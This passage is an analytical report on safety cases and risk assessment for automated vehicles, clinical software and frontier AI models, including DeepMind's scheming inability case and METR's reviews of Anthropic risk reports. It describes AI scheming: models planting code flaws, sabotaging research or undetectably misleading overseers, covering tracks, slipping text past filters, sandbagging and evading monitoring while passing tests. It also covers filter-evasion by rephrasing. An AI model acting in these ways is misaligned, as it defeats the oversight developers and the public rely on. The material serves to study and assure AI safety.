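Regulators have adopted much of this vocabulary. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how developers should deal with concerns that accident statistics do not capture. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human baseline, the "careful and competent" driver, and leaves much of the detail to later rules.

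In 2021 Waymo proposed that the US government let manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step towards regulation. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry still had no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. Regulators can also ask for narrower documents. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan because the company was expanding the conditions in which its taxis operate. Such a plan is not a safety case, so its approval should not count as a review of the company's whole argument.

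### Clinical software in England

The National Health Service in England has a more direct requirement in its standard DCB0129, under which manufacturers of health software must keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, oversees the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or practice that uses the software, and neither standard is specific to AI.

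Suppose a hospital buys a program that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient mentions an allergy to penicillin, and the program leaves it out. Part of the manufacturer's hazard log might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits an allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible harm | A doctor later prescribes the drug, and the patient has a severe reaction |
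| Causes | Background noise; an unusual drug name; the model drops the detail when it summarises |
| Controls | The program lists allergies separately; the doctor checks the note before saving it |
| Evidence | Tests on recorded consultations with different accents and noise levels |
| Passed to the hospital | Doctors need training and enough time to check each note |

In the safety case report, the claim would be that these controls reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Much of the support for that claim depends on doctors catching the program's errors. As an invented example, suppose patients mention an allergy in 10,000 consultations a year and the program omits it from one note in 500, which gives 20 faulty notes. If doctors catch nine in ten, two reach the patients' records. If the software stays the same but doctors come to trust it and catch only half, ten reach the records.

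The manufacturer can test how often the program omits an allergy from a note, but only the hospital can find out how often its doctors notice. An omission is hard to spot because nothing in the finished note looks wrong. If the manufacturer assumes careful checking and the hospital assumes reliable software, each can complete its hazard log without anyone supporting the claim that doctors catch the program's omissions. The hospital could test that claim by comparing a sample of saved notes with recordings of the consultations, with the patients' consent.

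Diagnostic software raises the same issue. In AMLAS, the acceptable error rates for a cancer-screening model depend partly on how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the result. They also depend on the equipment, since a model may perform differently on images from another type of X-ray machine. If a hospital buys a new scanner or stops having a second doctor read the images, the safety claim may no longer hold.

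Developers can address some clinical hazards when they train the model. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists a case study of the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. One hazard of such a system is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose pressure is already high. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that developers can penalise the model for that behaviour during training. The penalty is a design measure, and the safety case still needs evidence that it worked, from tests on patients' data that show how often the model makes the dangerous recommendation.

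Software that diagnoses or recommends treatment may also count as a medical device, which puts it under a separate regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). From April 2025 to May 2026, the agency ran the second phase of a trial programme for AI devices. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven case studies and recommends changes to the rules and to the support developers receive. It is not formal guidance, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on it to show that they comply.

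## Identifying the hazards of general-purpose AI models

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), risk assessment is especially hard for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people can use them in countless different situations. One customer uses a model to write tax software and another uses it to plan a chemistry experiment. With a single-purpose system, such as a pedestrian detector or a program that drafts doctors' notes, analysts can start by asking how its job could go wrong.

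### Where the system ends

If the tank's analysts had drawn the boundary at the depot fence, they would have missed the pipeline company's pumping rate. Analysts of an AI model can draw the boundary in at least three places, and each gives a different list of hazards. Suppose the model is good at finding flaws in software.

| Boundary | A hazard inside it | Something it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
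| The model alone | It can write code that exploits a flaw | The tools that would run the code, and the filters that might block it |
| The model with its tools, memory and filters | It runs the code against a live website by mistake | Users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces |
| The whole service, with users and staff | Staff see a warning but take two days to suspend the account | Copies of the model that someone has stolen |

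Mylius applied STPA to a model that does research inside an AI company and defined the system as the whole company, including the staff who use the model, the software that monitors it and the teams that maintain its safeguards. Only the internet was outside the system. This wide boundary lets an analyst treat a slow decision by staff as a cause of harm, but the work grows quickly. Mylius listed 18 hazards for this one use of one model.

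*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that safety case writers who need a convincing argument may choose a context narrower than the one in which the model will operate. The argument then omits any hazard outside that context, even though no one has controlled it.

Even with a sensible system boundary, nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. In a HAZOP, the team looks for ways each part could deviate from what it should do. For a general-purpose model, that would be something like "respond usefully to any request", which gives the team almost no specific deviations to look for.

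The model's abilities also change from one version to the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, solved about 60%. A hazard analysis of the first model would have been a poor guide to the hazards of the second. Abilities can also grow after release, when users connect a model to better tools. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff therefore treat the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

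Finally, some harms involve an adversary, who can make a safeguard fail more often than its usual rate. The tank's shut-off fails on about 1.5 demands in 1,000, and nobody is trying to cause those failures. Suppose a filter blocks 999 harmful requests in 1,000. An attacker can rephrase a request until it gets through and then publish the wording, after which the filter may fail every time. The model itself might even work against its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare risk assessment for AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

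Safety engineers have usually left deliberate attacks to security specialists, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields. Analysts who assess the misuse of AI have to work in both.

### Threat models and capability thresholds

AI developers usually write about *threat models* rather than hazardous events. A threat model describes a way an AI model could contribute to harm. In one common threat model, a person with basic scientific training uses the AI model to make a known biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues suggest that "threat model" corresponds to "hazardous event" in Guide 51.

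A threat model corresponds only roughly to an event such as "the tank overflows", which is a single event whose frequency a depot can count. A threat model usually contains an actor, a target and several events in sequence, so it is closer to the whole path from the stuck gauge to the fire. Analysts have to split it into steps before they can estimate how often it might occur.

Hazards and hazardous events are easy to confuse. Feakins and colleagues list "CBRN capabilities" (an ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and "Deceptive Alignment" (a model concealing goals that differ from its developer's) as hazardous events, but neither is an event. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is a potential source of harm, so under Guide 51 it would be a hazard, and Murray and colleagues do classify capabilities as hazards. The distinction matters in a hazard log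 because if "biological capability" is entered as an event, one row has to cover both a customer who tricks the chatbot and a spy who steals the model, although these need different controls.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds for each risk it tracks. For cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

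Capability thresholds resemble safety integrity levels (SILs) in that a higher level demands more rigour, but they describe how dangerous the model may be rather than how reliable a safeguard must be. The "High" threshold sets no maximum failure rate for a filter, unlike SIL 2, which set one for the tank's shut-off. Capability thresholds are closer to the quantity of a dangerous substance above which European law puts a chemical site under stricter rules.

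The depot's engineers also derived their SIL from a tolerable frequency of fatal fires. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and given little justification for them.

The requirements for an integrity level are also defined before anyone builds a system that needs it, whereas OpenAI was still working out its requirements for the "Critical" level while developing a model that needed them. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be enough at "Critical", and it promised to halt further development of a model at that level until it had. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model was close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks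 later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Thresholds depend on tests that can detect when a model has crossed them. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that such tests only establish a lower bound on what a model can do, since testers who fail to get a model to do something have not shown that it can't. OpenAI responds by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a model described as "above the threshold" may have been shown to be dangerous or may only have had inconclusive test results.

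### How developers choose their risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- heavy reliance on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe more likely
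- automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in key fields, including AI itself.

The list has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues trace this to an earlier version of the policy, which put off a decision about cyberattacks, and to the February 2026 version, which dropped the category. Anthropic does commit to using the risk reports it publishes every three to six months to explain its criteria for choosing threat models.

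OpenAI published its criteria in 2025. It tracks a risk closely if the risk is:

- **plausible**, with a causal route from the model to severe harm
- **measurable**, so that tests can follow the relevant ability
- **severe**
- **net new**, meaning that people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- **instantaneous or irremediable**, so that nobody could step in to limit the harm.

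Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Others, such as nuclear weapons and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in tests), went on a list for further research.

These criteria sort risks that somebody has already thought of, so they don't replace a search for new ones. The second criterion would also be odd in a hazard log, where a hazard that nobody can test for stays open because the uncertainty makes it more worrying. OpenAI's research list partly keeps such risks open, since it commits the company to developing threat models and tests for them.

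In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. It has a different list of hazards: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added an earlier warning level to its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that this "tracked" level triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a "critical" level. It resembles an alarm set below a tank's shut-off level, provided that the two levels do not depend on the same test. Anterola and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much harm the model is expected to add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model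 can do. A model could therefore be over OpenAI's "High" threshold and under Google DeepMind's.

In September 2025 Mylius found that the developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic method for finding hazards. Later that month, however, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments included "systematic risk identification", and OpenAI now refers to "structured processes". But OpenAI's account mostly lists whom it consults, including its own researchers, outside experts and governments. It does not set out steps for finding a risk that none of them had raised, so Mylius's criticism still applies to it. Without those steps, a second team cannot repeat the search and compare results the way the two groups at the warfarin clinic did.

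### Catastrophes only?

Developers' main frameworks cover only very severe harm, although they draw the line in different places.

| Framework | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Existential threats, fundamental destabilisation of global systems and similar harms, with no figure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
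| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |

An incident that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would fall under OpenAI's second framework but not its first.

OpenAI sets the high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Both companies say they deal with lesser harms elsewhere, for example through Anthropic's usage policy. The Nimrod review gives this approach some support, because it faulted military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

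Feakins and colleagues object that the same flaw can cause harm at any scale. A model that has learned the wrong goal might waste a customer's time or contribute to a disaster. They ask whether the flaw becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. They also cite sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could reinforce bias or cause psychological harm without killing thousands.

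The objection is strongest when a developer applies the severity limit before looking for hazards. The depot's engineers listed hazards first and ranked them later, so they could still use minor incidents, such as deliveries that set off the alarm, as evidence about the risk of a fire. An AI developer that has one team handle minor harms and another assess catastrophes can get the same benefit only if the first team's findings reach the second.

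Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model and cover little of how the developer built it. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a bird-strike test before release is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, such decisions include whether to remove weapons-related material from the training data and whether to adopt a design whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

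The current frameworks partly address this. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, and Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that only its own staff use. However, these measures mostly respond to a dangerous ability that a model already has or is close to having. Guide 51 puts removing the hazard first, and filtering the training data is closer to removal than filtering the finished model's answers.

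The developers' lists may be incomplete even for catastrophic risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of these risks if current trends continue. With practical countermeasures, the estimate stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks have no separate category for any of these three.

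These figures are judgements, and they depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. The study's examples include a loss of more than $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of annual world economic output. Harms such as unemployment would also come from many companies' models together, so a safety case for one model could hardly show that it had prevented them. Still, a developer that leaves such risks out ought to say who else is assessing them.

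### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear industry use probabilistic risk assessment to trace sequences of failures and calculate how often they would damage a reactor's core. The method depends on breaking the plant into parts whose failure rates are known or can be modelled. A neural network does not divide up in this way, so Wisakanto and colleagues start from the model's properties. In outline, their method has five steps:

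1. List the system's *aspects*: what it can do, which dangerous subjects it knows about, and what its tools and surroundings allow.
2. Use the list to look for hazards, including those that arise only when several aspects combine.
3. Trace causal paths from these aspects to harm in society, working in both directions.
4. Split each path into parts, estimate likelihood and severity within broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions.
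5. Combine the estimates in a report card, which decision-makers compare with their criteria for acceptable risk.

Step 2 is the most useful addition to what developers describe, because it gives analysts a list to work through. Suppose a model knows a lot about pathogens and can place orders online. Separate tests of these abilities might raise no concern, but an analyst who had to consider them together would probably ask what the model could buy.

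Likelihood and severity bands are often a factor of ten wide, which avoids false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If an accident has a likelihood of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. That hundredfold range may be enough to decide which hazard to study first, but not to show that the risk meets a target of one death a year.

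### From test scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues, most of whose core team works at the research organisation SaferAI, go further and estimate yearly losses from cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** They selected nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, such as a fairly skilled criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
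3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The figures come from past incidents, reports by security firms and police, and an expert's review.
4. **Choose a measure of AI ability.** They used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts look at the hardest task a model can solve and judge how much such a model would change each factor.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a range for the yearly loss.

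An attack's chance of success can be estimated by dividing the attack into stages, such as getting into the network and moving through it. Every stage must succeed, so the estimate is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages having worked.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual loss is 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $50 million. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 25% to 40%, the overall chance rises from 5% to 8%. Suppose AI also attracts 10 more groups, lets each group make 25 attempts a year, and raises the damage per success to $1.1 million. The expected loss becomes 60 × 25 × 0.08 × $1.1 million = $132 million. This is more than two and a half times the original loss, although no factor has grown by more than 60%, so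 a threshold based on one ability could miss the increase.

Step 5 has the weakest support. The tank's engineers had maintenance records for their gauge, but no records connect a puzzle score with the number of criminals who will attempt an attack. In a related study described in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), experts read the description of a Cybench task, assumed that the model could solve nothing harder, and estimated the chance that someone using it would succeed in developing malware. The chance without AI was 25%. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it remains an open question whether even very good forecasters can usefully answer questions like this.

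Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine assessed only the small-company ransom scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts. On the ransom scenario, which both the humans and the model assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

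In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The expected loss fell in the other two, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The language model used for the estimates generated the rationale that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. This cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the estimates expressed uncertainty.

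The models also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders do not respond. They cannot cover types of attack that nobody has imagined. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers at least lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

### What one published estimate rests on

Anterola and colleagues build on this work, using a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti for the harm that cybercrime does without AI. The estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources: a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. They scaled the two surveys up to the whole world. The total excludes stolen intellectual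 property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

If AI increased cybercrime by a tenth, it would add about $50 billion a year to the central estimate. The uncertainty range is $900 billion wide, so nobody could detect that increase by comparing yearly totals. Analysts therefore have to estimate the effect of AI separately.

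Anterola and colleagues do this with a calculation like SaferAI's, then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower if only approved customers have access. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards. This is useful because the same model can be acceptable under one form of release and unacceptable under another. But the release factors, attack numbers and success rates are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

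### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns much of this into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers that do not sign it must show this another way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

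The Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with that chapter, so the framework shows how one developer interprets each stage.

| Stage | What the Code asks for | How OpenAI responds |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Consider four set risks (CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation), look for others, and write scenarios | Covers the four, and develops scenarios and threat models |
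| Analysis | Test the model, gather other information, model the risk, and estimate probability and severity | Makes estimates for three of the four |
| Acceptance | Define risk tiers and a safety margin, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Compares the model with its tiers and judges the remaining risk |

OpenAI is still working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and has not defined tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but monitoring cannot support a decision made before release.

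When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The tank's engineers did something similar when they tied Claim 3.1 to how often operators test the sounder. But OpenAI uses a different standard for "acceptable", because its tiers describe what a model can do and its framework gives no tolerable frequency of harm. An outside reviewer could check whether the company had followed its procedure but, as with Waymo, could not compare the remaining risk with a published number.

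## What AI developers have published and what reviewers found

Google DeepMind published a structured safety case for one of its models in 2025, and Anthropic has published longer risk reports since that year. Outside reviewers have examined both, so readers can see how well each developer connects the hazards it names to its conclusion.

### DeepMind's inability argument

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. Its argument was that the model lacked the skills to act on such aims, which avoided the need to prove that it had none. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that.

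The company had three threat models for an AI model working inside a developer. It might plant flaws in code, spoil research, or mislead people who make important decisions. In simplified form, the argument was:

- Claim 1: The model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned.
  - Claim 1.1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and using that knowledge).
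    - Evidence: expert opinion about situational awareness; the view that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm.
  - Claim 1.2: The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Evidence: five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If Claim 1.1 is true, a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect, so DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked one of them.

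Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on two stealth tests, one that required it to cover its tracks and another that required it to get prohibited text past an automatic filter. It also failed many of the situational awareness tests. The results on misleading people were less reassuring, because current models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind acknowledged weaknesses in its tests, writing that readers should take its comparisons with humans "with a pinch of salt" and calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

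### Missing links

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument. They used Assurance 2.0, the method of claims and defeaters described earlier, and started by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the top claim and letting the company comment on their draft.

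The reviewers looked for the documents that normally lie behind a safety case. Their findings cover almost every step from hazard to claim.

| Step | What the reviewers found in the published material |
|---|---|
| Define the system | A description of the models and tests, but no definition of the deployed system or its boundary |
| Find hazards | Three threat models in prose, with no hazard log and no argument that the list is complete |
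| Rank hazards | No structured assessment of severity or probability |
| Set targets | None |
| Derive and verify requirements | Detailed tests, not linked to safety requirements or levels of confidence |
| State the residual risk | No summary |
| Keep the case valid | Covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable conditions for expiry |

DeepMind did not clearly define what its safety case covered, which makes the other gaps harder to fill. It wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and the hazards would differ between the two. The reviewers also could not tell whether the "model" included its tools, memory and filters.

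DeepMind did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The equivalent at the depot would be claiming that the tank will not cause a serious fire without stating how many deaths make a fire serious.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, the company acknowledged that AI models might work too fast for their overseers to follow, and that developers might save money by watching them less closely than they watch human staff. DeepMind still expected the argument to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The method requires both before engineers can accept a residual doubt.

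Claim 1.1 is probably the weakest part of the argument. DeepMind's sources support the idea that situational awareness matters for scheming, but they do not establish how much a model needs. For the claim about human oversight, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" but gave only a short analogy with employees. The reviewers offer two counterexamples in which a single faulty change got through ordinary controls. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in August 2012, an error in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm more than $460 million within an hour.

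Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example counts. That example is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, though, and DeepMind's reasoning was mainly about deliberate sabotage. A narrower claim about scheming alone would be easier to defend, but other safety cases would then have to cover mistakes and misuse.

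### How much the tests support

The reviewers rated in words how strongly the test results support each claim.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
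| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The argument has weaker support where it infers a general ability from a test score. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Treating all eleven as separate evidence is a milder version of counting the tank's display and alarm as two protections when both depend on one gauge. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, in which case it could do better when connected to better software.

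These ratings are a small team's judgements, and no other team has repeated them. Some of the reviewers' demands also exceed what their argument supports. For example, they write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing alone cannot show. That is the standard for airliners, and nobody has derived a similar target for an AI model.

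The criticism is most serious if DeepMind used the case to decide whether to deploy the model, but the reviewers could not determine whether it did. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been a research exercise. DeepMind may also have a hazard log, risk targets and other records that it has not published, so the reviewers showed only that an outsider could not follow the path from hazards to claim.

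The reviewers could see many of the main problems when they first read the case. They write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. A developer could do the same check in a few days by trying to fill in the first table above.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began by assessing its deployed models as practice for obligations that might later apply under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Unlike DeepMind's top claim, this conclusion states that some risk remains.

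Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, paraphrased here:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely.
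4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

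Although Anthropic calls the document a risk report, this section has much of the structure of a safety case. Claim 7 corresponds to the claim that the tank's hazard log includes every credible event. DeepMind's published argument had no such claim. Anthropic could also still rely on its safeguards if a model turned out to be badly misaligned, whereas DeepMind's argument depended entirely on what the model could not do.

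These lines of defence may not be independent. If Claim 1 is wrong because the model has strong covert capabilities, the model might also behave well in the tests behind Claim 3 and avoid the monitoring behind Claims 5 and 6. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the section's limitations. A reviewer should ask how much support the other claims would still have if Claim 1 were false.

Anthropic also asked Claude, its own AI model, to review the assessment. This review may catch errors, but it adds little independent support because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

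The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes two changes from Anthropic's previous report, published in February. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months. During that time, Anthropic had credited the classifier with more protection than it gave, a fault similar to the one in the Nimrod's safety case, where analysts relied on a fire suppression system that was not there.

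### What METR disputed

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. It has found some of their conclusions more convincing than the arguments for them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though the reviewers wanted more analysis in places. METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the automated R&D section of the February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from its models automating R&D in any field was very unlikely, based partly on a survey about how people used the model.

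METR objected that the survey was too small, offered too few response options and framed its questions poorly. METR's earlier research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. One person left a question unanswered, and Anthropic counted this as a negative response in its summary. METR also found a gap in the threat model, because AI could add to the danger by speeding up AI research considerably before it automated that research completely.

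METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. A safety case can therefore reach a true claim through an argument that fails, and readers who have only the argument cannot know that the claim is true. Similar outside evidence may not be available for the next model.

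The disagreement in November was about the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double.

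*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the unpublished copy that METR received. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

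An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold, but it is too uncertain to show whether the true value is also below it. The tank's engineers would have the same problem if they claimed SIL 2 based on a failure probability just inside the band, with an error range that went well outside it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

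### What reviewers were allowed to see

METR's access varied a lot between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. METR had access only to the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

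For the November work on automated R&D, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

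That concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk METR was assessing. But withholding it leaves the public with a conclusion and only part of the argument. METR partly made up for this by disclosing that there were redactions and listing the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgement, much as a second workshop tested the first at the warfarin clinic.

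Another question is who chooses the reviewer. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

### Models that suspect a test

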